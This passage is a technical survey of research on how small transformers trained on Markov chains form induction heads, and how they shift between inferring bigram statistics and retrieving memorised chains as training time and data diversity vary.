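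The standard transformer learned the predicted attention patterns in the hierarchical task. One first-layer head attended one step back and another two steps back. The second layer attended most to full matches but also to partial matches, even with a start token available. Under the independent prior, the trained model with a start token divided its attention between exact matches and that token, but the published attention patterns for this prior come only from the simplified architecture.

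*From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) examines the outputs of ordinary transformers on independent rows. A two-layer transformer also came close to the pseudo-count rule, but a one-layer transformer did not. A one-layer Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier positions, followed the rule more closely than the two-layer transformer did.

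The symmetry of the data may explain why the trained heads test whether tokens are equal. Under both priors, renaming the tokens consistently doesn't change the probability of a sequence. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* proves that idealised gradient descent preserves this symmetry in the simplified architecture if the starting weights have it. With the copying heads in place, the second layer can then only test whether two tokens are the same. But it could still compare tokens at different distances, so symmetry alone doesn't produce the construction.

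### Where the fit is imperfect

The researchers built part of the construction into the models before training. They fixed the start token's vector to the neutral one, so the models learned how much to attend to the token but not what it should contribute. In the model trained without a start token, they initialized the first-layer heads to copy, although training could change them. Because of this initialization, that model provides evidence only about the matching layer.

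The models trained on the hierarchical prior gave more weight to agreement on the recent token than on the older one, so the simplest version of the estimator, which weights every agreement equally, does not describe them. The unequal weighting makes sense because contexts that share their recent token also share a parent row. The best values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ remain unknown for both priors.

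The comparison also doesn't show how close the models came to the best possible prediction for related rows, because all the baselines in that test used equal pseudo-counts. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) computes the Bayes-optimal prediction numerically, but for a different source. That source is a chain of order 1 over 64 tokens in which every row is a randomly reshaped copy of one unknown base distribution. Eight-layer transformers came within 0.007 bits per token of the optimum (one bit is 0.69 nats) at every tested context length up to 64. Two-layer models had larger gaps but were also trained less.

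Feder and Urbanke looked separately at predictions made when the current token occurs for the first time. An induction head has no match here, so partial matching for order 1 would fall back on token counts. After 64 tokens of the most strongly reshaped chains, a predictor based on token counts was 0.211 bits worse than the optimum, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse. On a source whose rows shared no unknown base distribution, the transformer predicted almost uniformly, as it should. These larger models evidently learned when other contexts are informative and extracted more from them than token frequencies. Feder and Urbanke caution that a near-optimal loss does not prove that a network carries out the Bayesian calculation.

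The estimator also cannot identify which context length suits the source, because its mixing weights depend on the number of matches at each length, not on how well each length has predicted the sequence so far. The transformers in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) appear to select a suitable length. After training on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains, they used bigram counts on new order-1 chains and four-token counts on new order-3 chains. Four-token counts would also have worked on the order-1 chains, but less efficiently. A single matching head with fixed weights would not switch between context lengths in this way, so some other part of the network must contribute.

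## Why the induction head appears suddenly in training

Training changes the weights in many small steps, yet the loss of a small transformer can stay almost flat for a long time and then fall steeply as an induction head forms. Olsson and colleagues saw a similar drop in language models. When the training data comes from Markov chains, researchers can identify the rule the model follows while the loss is flat and calculate what eventually moves the weights.

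### Uniform, unigram, then bigram predictions

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer models that start by giving every token about the same probability. The loss soon falls to the level of predictions from unigram counts. It then improves only slightly during a long plateau, until a second rapid drop takes it to the level of predictions from bigram counts.

Chains of order 2 add a stage. A model with three heads per layer first made uniform predictions, then used unigram counts, then bigram counts and finally three-token counts, again with long plateaus and sudden drops.

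The unigram stage could help or hinder a model in learning to use bigram counts. To find out which, Edelman and colleagues trained models on a range of distributions over chains, from ones where unigram counts are the best possible predictor to ones where they are no better than equal probabilities. For example, if a chain has two tokens and the same probability of switching from either one, each token makes up half of a long sequence whatever that probability is. Unigram counts then don't help predict the next token, but bigram counts still show how often the chain switches.

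Models trained on data without useful unigram statistics learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original distribution. Edelman and colleagues conclude that the unigram solution probably delays the bigram one.

### Why each layer's learning signal depends on the other

To explain the delay, Edelman and colleagues analyse a minimal model with only two sets of weights and no softmax. A vector $v$ stands in for the first layer. Its entry $v_1$ is the weight on the current position's own token, $v_2$ the weight on the token one step back, and so on. A matrix $W$ stands in for the second layer and gives a score to every pair of tokens. When the current token is $s_n$, position $i$ gets the score

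$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j\, W(s_n,\, s_{i-j+1})$$

and the model's output for a token is the total score of the positions that contain it. If only $v_2$ is non-zero and $W$ is the identity matrix, the model counts bigrams. If only $v_1$ is non-zero and every entry of $W$ is 1, it counts unigrams.

If all entries of $W$ are equal, the score does not depend on which earlier token a position has stored, so the gradient for $v$ contains no information about the right distance. The gradient mostly favours $v_1$ and shrinks quadratically with distance.

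By contrast, $W$ can start learning while all entries of $v$ are equal. Each position then stores an even mix of all the tokens so far, including the preceding one, so higher scores for matching pairs already improve the prediction a little. In the two-token case, one gradient step from constant starting weights raises the matching entries of $W$ about four times as much as the others. The entry $v_2$ becomes the largest in $v$ only at the next step.

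This order also explains the unigram stage. If $W$ has hardly changed by the time $v_1$ is larger than the other $v_i$, the model is close to the unigram solution.

The calculation only partly fits the trained transformers. Edelman and colleagues found less clear evidence that the transformers' second layer learns first. When they trained the minimal model, it spent much less time near the unigram solution than the transformers did, or skipped it altogether. They believe the same mechanism operates in transformers, perhaps in a different form.

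The minimal model also predicts that training temporarily strengthens attention to tokens an odd number of steps back, although only one step back is useful. To see why in the two-token case, let $\lambda$ be the sum of the two probabilities of staying on the same token, minus 1. Tokens $d$ steps apart then have correlation $\lambda^d$, and a match $d$ steps back helps to predict the next token roughly in proportion to $\lambda^{d+1}$. Over random chains, $\lambda$ is as often negative as positive, so the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ is zero for even $d$ and positive for odd $d$. Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in the first layer of real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss.

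### A reduced model with two growing parameters

Gibson and colleagues derive a reduced model that keeps the softmax. They assume an unlimited number of training sources, so the model cannot memorise them. Because all tokens are statistically interchangeable under the symmetric Dirichlet prior, each block of the attention matrices can be replaced with a single number. The model also learns a score for each distance between positions. Only two parameters grew much in training. These were one of the second layer's block numbers and the first layer's score for a distance of one step, which correspond to the two halves of an induction head.

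The parameter $\delta$ is the extra score that each position in the first layer gives to the position just before it. At position $i$, the preceding token's share of attention is

$$a_{i,i-1} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + i - 1}$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls matching in the second layer. If a share $m_i$ of the first layer's attention at position $i$ falls on copies of the current token, the second layer gives that position a score of $\beta m_i$. When $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both very large, the circuit is an exact induction head. When both are zero, each layer averages evenly over the context.

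A token's identity can reach the output by four routes, and the model's prediction is a weighted mix of the four:

| Weight | Prediction along this route | What it equals when $\delta = \beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_A$ | Repeat the current token | The current token |
| $w_B$ | The first layer's average at the last position | Unigram frequencies |
| $w_C$ | The second layer's average of the tokens | Unigram frequencies |
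| $w_D$ | The second layer's average of the first layer's averages | Roughly unigram frequencies |

The weights start at 1/4 each. Repeating the current token is a poor strategy on average, so gradient descent quickly reduces $w_A$ to zero and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. During the plateau that follows, the model predicts from unigram counts, though neither layer has learned to attend to anything in particular.

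### Two weak pushes off the plateau

A rough calculation, which replaces every count in the context by its expected value, suggests that the loss near the plateau changes only with the product $\beta\delta$. The plateau would then be a saddle point. The loss would fall if both parameters rose, but equally if both became negative, and training could drift either way. A more careful calculation by Gibson and colleagues finds two additional terms:

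$$\mathcal{L}(\beta, \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{unigram}} - c_\beta\, \beta - c_\delta\, \delta$$

Both coefficients are small and positive, so both parameters grow from the start.

The push on $\beta$ comes from the diluted copy of the preceding token. Take the three-token transition matrix from the earlier examples and suppose that the current token is A. In this chain, 41% of all tokens are A, but 61% of the tokens just before a B are. The untrained first layer stores an even average of the first $i$ tokens at position $i$. At position 50, this preceding token alone makes the expected share of As in the average about 0.004 higher if the position holds a B. Attending slightly more to positions with many stored As therefore favours tokens that tend to follow A. Each position contributes in proportion to $1/i$, and the contributions add up to the harmonic sum $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 +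 \dots + \tfrac1N$, which is roughly $\log N$. The coefficient is

$$c_\beta \approx w_C\, \frac{H_N}{N}\, I, \qquad I = \left\langle \sum_i p_i^2 \left( \sum_j \frac{T_{ij}^2}{p_j} - 1 \right) \right\rangle$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that token $j$ follows token $i$, $p_i$ is the long-run frequency of $i$, and the angle brackets are an average over chains. $I$ measures how strongly the next token depends on the current one.

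The formula leaves out a term for positions that hold the current token itself. Gibson and colleagues could not prove that this term is never negative, but they found numerically that it is negligible on average, and training depends on the average over many chains. The term can still matter for a single chain. With the three-token matrix, which seldom repeats a token, the sum inside $I$ is 0.10 and the omitted term is −0.19, so sequences from this chain alone would push $\beta$ down.

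The push on $\delta$ has nothing to do with induction. It comes from the $w_B$ route, where more attention to the preceding token amounts to predicting that this token will come back. If the context ends in B A, the route raises the probability of B. This is a bad way to predict, but slightly better than chance:

$$c_\delta \approx \frac{w_B F_1}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \left\langle \sum_i (T^2)_{ii} \right\rangle - 1 = \frac{V-1}{V^2\alpha + V}$$

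Here $(T^2)_{ii}$ is the probability of being at token $i$ again after two steps, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\alpha$ is the Dirichlet parameter. If successive tokens were independent, $F_1$ would be zero. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and the uniform prior, $F_1$ is about 0.08.

All of this excess comes from repeated tokens. The probability of going from A to B and back is the product of two entries from independent rows, so on average it is no higher than chance. But the probability of staying at A for two steps is the square of a single entry, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. The $w_B$ route therefore gives $\delta$ its initial push, though the finished induction head does not use this route.

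With $w_B$ and $w_C$ at 1/3, the growth rates on the plateau are

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

If the ten tokens are about equally common, $I$ is also about 0.08. In a context of 1,024 tokens, $H_N$ is 7.5, so $\beta$ grows seven or eight times as fast as $\delta$ and matching develops first, as in the minimal model.

These formulas suggest another possible reason why the models of Edelman and colleagues learned faster without useful unigram statistics. In a two-token chain whose rows are independent and uniform, $F_1$ is 1/6 and $I$ is about 0.07. If the chain instead has the same probability of switching from either token, drawn uniformly, unigram counts are useless, but $F_1$ rises to 1/3 and $I$ to 1/6. Removing the unigram signal can therefore also strengthen the bigram signal, which may account for some of the faster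 learning.

### The steep drop

Once both parameters are of order one, Gibson and colleagues find a cliff in the loss, which they attribute to the softmax. An example with fixed matching strength shows how the softmax produces this cliff. The example uses position 256, a vocabulary of ten equally common tokens and $\beta = 5$. The last column treats every position like position 256 and uses the mixing formula for partial matches from *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*.

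| $\delta$ | Attention to the preceding token | Weight of a match relative to a non-match | Share of bigram counts in the second layer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 1.02 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.05 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7% | 1.4 | 4% |
| 5 | 37% | 6.3 | 35% |
| 7 | 81% | 58 | 85% |

A steady increase in $\delta$ has almost no effect on the prediction between 0 and 3, but between 3 and 7 it replaces most of the unigram counts with bigram counts. Training also involves positive feedback. The more clearly a position stores its preceding token, the more the model gains from a higher $\beta$, and the higher $\beta$ is, the more the model gains from a higher $\delta$. As the second layer's prediction improves, its weight in the final mix also grows, which further increases both gradients.

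Both parameters were growing throughout the plateau, but too slowly to show in the loss. The sudden drop in the loss therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the weights or a lucky fluctuation.

### A test of the theory

The theory predicts that without the initial push on $\delta$, $\delta$ should grow as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. This is because the next term in the loss links the two parameters and makes $\delta$ grow at a rate proportional to $\beta$, which itself grows in proportion to $t$. Gibson and colleagues removed the push by resampling the second-to-last token after generating each sequence. The new token is no longer linked to the token that the model has to predict, so $F_1$ no longer contributes, but longer-range statistics stay intact.

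As predicted, both parameters of the reduced model grew linearly on ordinary sequences, while on resampled sequences $\beta$ still grew linearly but $\delta$ grew as $t^2$. This is good evidence for the account of the two pushes, because few other explanations would predict that the exponent for $\delta$ changes from 1 to 2.

A less constrained network, with learned embeddings and separate query, key and value matrices, followed these laws less closely. When its starting weights were large, $\beta$ grew much faster and $\delta$ had a quadratic component even on ordinary sequences. With small starting weights, neither parameter followed a simple law. In this network $\beta$ is a product of several trained matrices, so its growth rate depends on their current size.

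### How formation time depends on context length

On the plateau $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $H_N/N$. For a model that trains only on the prediction after the last token, the time until the induction head forms should therefore scale as

$$\tau \sim \frac{N}{H_N} \approx \frac{N}{\log N}$$

Models usually train on the prediction at every position. The push is stronger in shorter contexts, and the average over all lengths up to $N$ gives

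$$\tau \sim \frac{N}{H_1 + H_2/2 + \dots + H_N/N} \approx \frac{2N}{(\log N)^2}$$

If the context grows from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the first formula predicts that formation takes 3.2 times as long and the second 2.6 times.

Gibson and colleagues confirmed the $N/\log N$ law in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP block. They then tested both formulas on the less constrained network, where the results depended on the optimiser and the position encoding.

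| Optimiser | Position encoding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | A learned score for each distance | Consistent with both formulas |
| AdamW | A learned score for each distance | Roughly constant time when training on every position |
| AdamW | Rotary | The predicted scaling fails |

The optimiser AdamW divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. If a longer context shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, the division cancels that factor, which may be why formation time stopped depending on context length. Some dependence remained when the model was trained on the last token only, and Gibson and colleagues attribute it to noise from small batches of 64 sequences.

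Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so position and content act through the same weights, and no single parameter plays the role of $\delta$. This is a serious limitation because the full transformers in which Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits use rotary encoding.

Even the successful fits are only moderately strong evidence for the exact formulas. In the less constrained network, each curve had an adjustable offset and scale, and each point was the mean of three runs. Over a limited range of lengths, $N/\log N$ and $N/(\log N)^2$ have similar shapes.

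### A quadratic law on a different task

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a much stronger dependence on context length. In the paper's task, the context contains $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors. The model has two single-head attention layers, each of which appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it.

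If the vectors have $D$ entries, this model has $28D^2$ weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that training moves the weights through only 19 dimensions of the weight space, whatever $D$ and $N$ are. They assume that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, and that rotating the item, label or position vectors leaves the distribution unchanged. These rotations must then leave the average gradient unchanged too, so each block of a weight matrix can only be a combination of the identity matrix and one fixed matrix, which relates the positions of an item and its label. When they trained the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the final weights had this structure.

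Only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, as $\delta$ does for the preceding token. Another matches the final item against these stored items, as $\beta$ does. The third passes the second layer's result to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so it does not need the other 16 to form.

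They then analysed the three numbers alone, using input vectors at right angles to one another. The output weight always emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$. Matching comes next and attention to the preceding item last, both after a time proportional to $N^2$. Once the other two are in place, attention to the preceding item has a strong gradient and develops quickly. This order agrees with the other two analyses, in which the second layer also receives a useful signal before the first layer does. Nichani and colleagues assume the opposite order in their proof.

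The two theories differ greatly in their predictions for long contexts. An increase from 256 to 1,024 would multiply formation time by 16 under the quadratic law, compared with 3.2 under $N/\log N$. These are the main differences in the set-ups:

| | Gibson and colleagues | Muşat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Context | $N$ tokens from a Markov chain | $N$ item–label pairs |
| Earlier matches for the current token | About $N/10$ | 1 |
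| Loss | Log loss | Squared error |
| Position information | A learned score for each distance | Random vectors |
| Formation time, training on the last position | $N/\log N$ | $N^2$ |

The number of matches probably explains much of the disagreement. Both theories start from an untrained first layer that stores the preceding token with a weight of about $1/i$ at position $i$. In a Markov chain, the current token has occurred many times, including at early positions where this weight is relatively large, and the contributions add up to about $\log N$. The second layer spreads its attention over $N$ positions, so the push on $\beta$ is about $(\log N)/N$. In the item–label task, only one label is correct. For the timing proof, Muşat and colleagues also assume that the correct pair is always last in the context, where the stored signal is weakest. The signal and the attention to that label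 are then both of order $1/N$, so the push is of order $1/N^2$.

The loss function may also matter. On the plateau, the item–label model spreads its attention over all the pairs, so the correct label gets only about $1/N$ of the weight. The gradient of log loss is divided by the probability the model gives the correct answer, so with log loss the gradient for the same small improvement would be about $N$ times as large. By this rough estimate, formation time on the item–label task would be closer to linear in $N$. In the Markov task, the plateau probabilities don't shrink as the context grows, so changing the loss should not alter the scaling. Experiments that varied the number of matches and the loss separately could test both explanations.

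Other differences between the models are less likely to explain why the time grows as $N^2$. The model of Muşat and colleagues has to learn its output weight from zero, while the reduced Markov model starts with $w_C$ at 1/4, but learning the output weight takes time proportional only to $N$.

If the number and position of matches affect how long the induction head takes to form, the amount of repetition in the training data should too. Muşat and colleagues suggest that items that recur in clusters shorten the effective context and could speed up formation, but they leave this as a hypothesis.

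### Global statistics, copying and multiple heads

*Birth of a Transformer* studies a task that mixes global and in-context statistics. The same Markov chain generates every sequence, except that certain trigger tokens are always followed by a token fixed for that sequence. The model therefore needs both bigram probabilities that hold for all sequences, which it can store in its weights, and an induction head to predict the tokens that follow triggers. It learns the global bigrams before the in-context ones. This order makes sense because a global bigram prediction depends only on the current token and doesn't require two attention layers to work together. The paper also shows that three gradient steps can produce an induction head, with the later parts of the network learned before the earlier ones.

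The reduced model of Gibson and colleagues also leaves out part of the learning problem. It has no value matrices, so its second layer can copy tokens to the output from the start. Experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* suggest that a real network may take a while to learn this copying.

In these experiments, the context contains two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image of the same character as one of them, and the model has to give the matching label. There are five possible labels, and the pairing of characters with labels changes from sequence to sequence. Training again had a plateau, during which the model gave equal probability to the two labels in the context and was right about half the time. As in the unigram stage, it used the contents of the context without yet matching anything. Accuracy then rose abruptly to nearly 100% as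 induction heads formed.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* investigates the cause of the jump by clamping selected activations, which means fixing them at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual. If clamping one part in its finished form makes the jump come earlier, learning that part contributed to the delay. An ablation after training can't show this, because it tests only the finished network. The paper identifies three sub-circuits that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the abrupt change. One copies the label to the output, a step that most earlier work had assumed to be easy. Properties of the data also shift the time of the jump by changing how quickly the sub-circuits form.

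All eight heads in the trained network's second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights once for each second-layer head, with only that head active. Each head eventually learned the task on its own, but the jump came later than with all eight. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network and became the strongest there. The other heads emerged in a different order in the full network than when trained alone, which suggests that heads affect one another's development. For example, the second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest alone.

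Gibson and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues both use models with one head per layer, so the formation times in those models don't include the speed-up from extra heads.

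## When a model recalls a source and when it infers a new one

The theory of how an induction head forms assumes an unlimited supply of training sources, which leaves the model nothing to memorise. With a limited set of chains, a model can use the retrieval strategy instead. To study when a two-layer transformer does this, Park and colleagues trained separate models on sets of different sizes, from 4 to 2,048 chains. They generated new sequences of 512 tokens at every training step, so a model could memorise the chains but not the sequences.

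### Four strategies

Park and colleagues describe the models' behaviour with the same four strategies that Gibson and colleagues later compared with their models' outputs: inference from unigram or bigram counts, and retrieval based on either. The two retrieval strategies differ only in how they weight the stored matrices. If $T^{(k)}$ is a training matrix, $\mu^{(k)}$ its stationary distribution, and all the chains are equally common in training, the weights are

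$$w_k^{\text{unigram}} \propto \prod_{i} \mu^{(k)}_{s_i}, \qquad w_k^{\text{bigram}} \propto \prod_{i} T^{(k)}_{s_{i-1} s_i}$$

Suppose the training set contains just two chains over A, B and C. One is the chain from the earlier examples, which seldom repeats an A. The other tends to repeat its tokens:

| Current token | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
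| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the long run, this second chain produces 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, almost the same as the original chain's 41%, 41% and 18%. Unigram retrieval therefore gives the original chain a weight of just 52% after A B A C A B B A. Bigram retrieval gives it 99.7%, because the original matrix was about 360 times as likely as the second to produce the transitions in this sequence.

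| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Bigram inference, with pseudo-counts | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.390 | 0.407 | 0.203 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.102 | 0.599 | 0.299 |

Unigram retrieval still depends on the current token, because it reads off row A of each stored matrix.

### Telling the strategies apart

To test whether a model uses bigram statistics, Park and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the context. Shuffling leaves the unigram counts unchanged but removes the information about which token followed which. They measured how much further the model's predictions moved from the true matrix, and divided this by the error of a predictor that knows the chain's long-run frequencies exactly. A score near zero means the order of the tokens hardly mattered.

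Shuffling can't separate bigram retrieval from bigram inference, since both depend on the order. For that, they gave the model sequences from a new chain and collected its predictions into a matrix $\hat T$. They then looked for the closest match to $\hat T$ among the training matrices, and for the closest match among equally many freshly drawn ones:

$$\text{proximity to retrieval} = 1 - \frac{\min_{T \in \text{training}} \text{KL}(T, \hat T)}{\min_{T \in \text{fresh}} \text{KL}(T, \hat T)}$$

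A model with no preference for its training chains scores about 0, and a model that reproduces one of them exactly scores 1.

These tests assign every model to a single strategy, but a model's behavior can also fall between strategies. Park and colleagues therefore fitted a weighted mix of the four strategies' predictions to the model's own at each checkpoint saved during training. The fits were almost perfect. Although the fitting used only sequences from training chains, the same mixing weights also predicted how well the model would do on new chains. This is a fairly demanding check, because strategies that perform about equally well on training chains can differ widely on new ones.

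### The map over training time and diversity

The results form a map with training time on one axis and the number of chains on the other. In outline:

| Training chains | Early in training | Later | After much more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Unigram strategies | Bigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
| Intermediate | Unigram strategies | Bigram inference | Slow return to bigram retrieval |
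| Many | Unigram inference | Bigram inference | Bigram inference |

Measured after 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell only gradually as the number of training chains increased from 4, then dropped abruptly at 64. With more than 64 training chains, the models predicted new chains almost as well as the ones they had trained on.

With 128 chains, the model's ability to predict new chains did not last. An induction head formed at around 600 steps, and the error fell on both new and training chains. The error then kept falling slowly on training chains but rose again on new ones. Park and colleagues saw this transient generalisation mostly between 32 and 1,024 chains. Their fitted weights show bigram retrieval gradually replacing bigram inference. They could also read training matrices out of individual MLP neurons after the return to retrieval, but not while the model was using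 bigram inference. It is therefore unlikely that the error on new chains rose merely because the induction head had become less accurate.

Both results have precedents on other tasks. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a diversity threshold for transformers trained on linear regression problems. According to Park and colleagues, models trained on few problems averaged over the ones they had seen, while models trained on many could solve new ones from the context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a model's in-context accuracy on a classification task could decline while its training loss was still improving.

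More context can harm a model that retrieves stored chains when the chain is new. In a short context, the model averages over many stored chains, so its predictions are close to equal probabilities. In a long context, it puts nearly all the weight on the chain that fits best. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and a uniform prior, equal probabilities are on average 0.37 nats from a new row, while the corresponding row of another random chain is 0.90 nats away. The best-fitting chain is closer than a random one, but Park and colleagues found that with a large enough vocabulary, even the nearest stored chain is a worse guess than the average of all the stored chains.

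### How much a model gains by recalling

Models sometimes learn to infer even though retrieval predicts the training chains better. Ideal bigram retrieval gives the true chain a starting weight of $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of training chains, so over a whole sequence it loses at most $\ln K$ nats compared with a predictor that knows the chain. For 128 chains that is 4.9 nats. Bigram counting has to estimate a whole ten-by-ten table, and under the uniform prior it loses about 50 nats over 256 tokens, or 0.2 nats per token.

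Gibson and colleagues compared the ideal predictors on sequences of different lengths, using 128 chains. Bigram retrieval came close to its best performance after about 100 tokens, and unigram retrieval after about 1,000. Bigram counting performed about as well as bigram retrieval only at about 10,000 tokens.

A larger training set barely changes this. For 7,000 chains, $\ln K$ is only 8.9 nats, so retrieval would still be a much better strategy if a model could store all the matrices. Explaining the map therefore requires explaining why models learn the weaker strategy at all, and why some keep it.

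### Training as a trade-off between loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) answers both questions by treating training as Bayesian inference, with strategies as the hypotheses and training data as the evidence. A simple strategy starts with a high prior probability, and a strategy with a lower loss gains probability as evidence accumulates.

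They consider only two strategies, inference and retrieval. After $t$ training steps on $K$ sources, the logarithm of the odds in favour of retrieval is

$$\eta(t, K) = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(K) - \ln 2\,\big(C_{\text{ret}}(K)^{\beta} - C_{\text{inf}}^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the average loss of inference on the training sources minus that of retrieval, and $C_{\text{ret}}$ and $C_{\text{inf}}$ are the complexities of retrieval and inference. Ideally, a strategy's complexity would be the length of the shortest program that carries it out, but no algorithm can calculate this length in general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead compress each strategy's code and data with several compression programs and use the smallest result. The data for retrieval include all the sources, so its complexity grows with $K$.

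The model's prediction is then a mix of the two strategies:

$$\hat\pi = \sigma(\eta)\,\hat\pi_{\text{ret}} + (1 - \sigma(\eta))\,\hat\pi_{\text{inf}}, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Of the three fitted parameters, the exponent $\alpha$ reflects the usual finding that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of training, so later steps add less evidence than earlier ones. The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises complexity, and $\gamma$ sets how fast evidence accumulates.

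Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours inference. If retrieval has the lower loss, the evidence eventually outweighs the complexity term and the model switches to retrieval. The switch happens almost at once when there are few sources, but may take longer than any training run when there are many. On this account, the diversity threshold and transient generalisation both come from the same slowly moving boundary between inference and retrieval.

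Wurgaft and colleagues tested the equation on three tasks, none of which used Markov chains. In one, the model receives balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The others are linear regression and a classification task with labelled items in the context. For each configuration, they fitted the three parameters on some combinations of training time and diversity and predicted the results for the other combinations.

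| Task | Agreement with the transformer's predictions | Correlation between predicted and measured position between the two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The middle column gives means over many configurations with different network widths, context lengths and task dimensions. The separately fitted mixes of Park and colleagues would need over 900 parameters for many of these maps. Three parameters are too few to fit every point on a map independently, so the agreement is good evidence that the equation has roughly the right form. It is weaker evidence for the interpretation, because anything that favours inference early and retrieval late would produce a similar boundary.

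### Predicting when generalisation fades

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the training time at which a model is halfway between inference and retrieval:

$$t^*(K) = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(C_{\text{ret}}(K)^{\beta} - C_{\text{inf}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Because the exponent outside the brackets is greater than 1, Wurgaft and colleagues predict that $t^*$ grows faster than linearly with the number of sources. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple $t^*$. The prediction held in the urn task except at the two longest times, where the models took longer than predicted to return to retrieval. Wurgaft and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate in this experiment because doing so made the models follow the predicted course more closely, and they suggest that the effect of lowering it wears off late in training.

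Wurgaft and colleagues also found that even at high diversity, a model drifts slowly towards retrieval as training continues. This conflicts with a claim by Raventós and colleagues that further training at high diversity only brings a model closer to inference.

The time can become practically infinite if $\Delta L$ approaches zero, which happens when there are so many sources that both strategies make nearly the same predictions. This is plausible for urns. With eight types of ball and 128 draws, estimating the proportions from scratch adds only about nine nats to the loss, so a model gains almost nothing by memorising the urns if there are many more than 10,000 of them. For Markov chains over ten tokens, $\Delta L$ would approach zero only with far more chains than any training set contains, so a model that continued to infer indefinitely would have to do so for some other reason.

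### Which circuit forms first

Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to how fast circuits form. They trained on sequences of 256 tokens and used their induction score to detect bigram inference. Using a binary search over the number of chains, they estimated the threshold at about 94. Park and colleagues tried only powers of two, and 94 lies between 64 and 128, so the two estimates are compatible.

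Their argument starts from a model that mixes the predictions of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

The loss is $-\log\hat\pi$, so gradient descent changes the weight $\vartheta$ in the direction of

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \vartheta} = \frac{\hat\pi_a - \hat\pi_b}{\hat\pi}$$

and the circuit that currently gives the correct token a higher probability gains weight. The gradients that train the two circuits are also multiplied by $\vartheta$ and $1-\vartheta$. If $\vartheta$ has reached 0.9, circuit $a$ receives nine times the multiplier of circuit $b$. An early lead therefore tends to grow, even if the other circuit would have been better after full training.

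In the Markov task, unigram retrieval competes with the induction head. The time an induction head takes to form hardly depends on the number of chains, but memorisation slows as chains are added, presumably because each one supplies a smaller share of the training sequences. With few chains, unigram retrieval develops first and keeps the induction head from forming, while with many chains the induction head forms first.

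This account predicts that identical set-ups near the threshold can end differently. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with different random starting weights on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, others still had not formed one after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

As the number of chains grows, unigram frequencies identify the right one less accurately, and at some point bigram counting achieves a lower training loss than unigram retrieval. Another possible explanation for the threshold is that it marks this point. Gibson and colleagues made two interventions that bear on this explanation.

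One experiment reduced the gradient that trains the first layer's attention to the preceding token to a tenth of its normal size, and trained for ten times as many steps to compensate. This did not change the data, the loss of any strategy, or the model's predictions at any given setting of the weights, but the threshold still roughly doubled. Neither capacity nor a change in which strategy is better can explain that, so the speed of learning must affect the threshold.

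In the other intervention, they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP block a learned vector that identified the true chain. This raised the threshold about tenfold. The result fits the same explanation, but less clearly, because the model no longer has to work out the chain from the context. The intervention therefore lowers the loss that retrieval can reach as well as making it faster to learn.

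### A second threshold set by capacity

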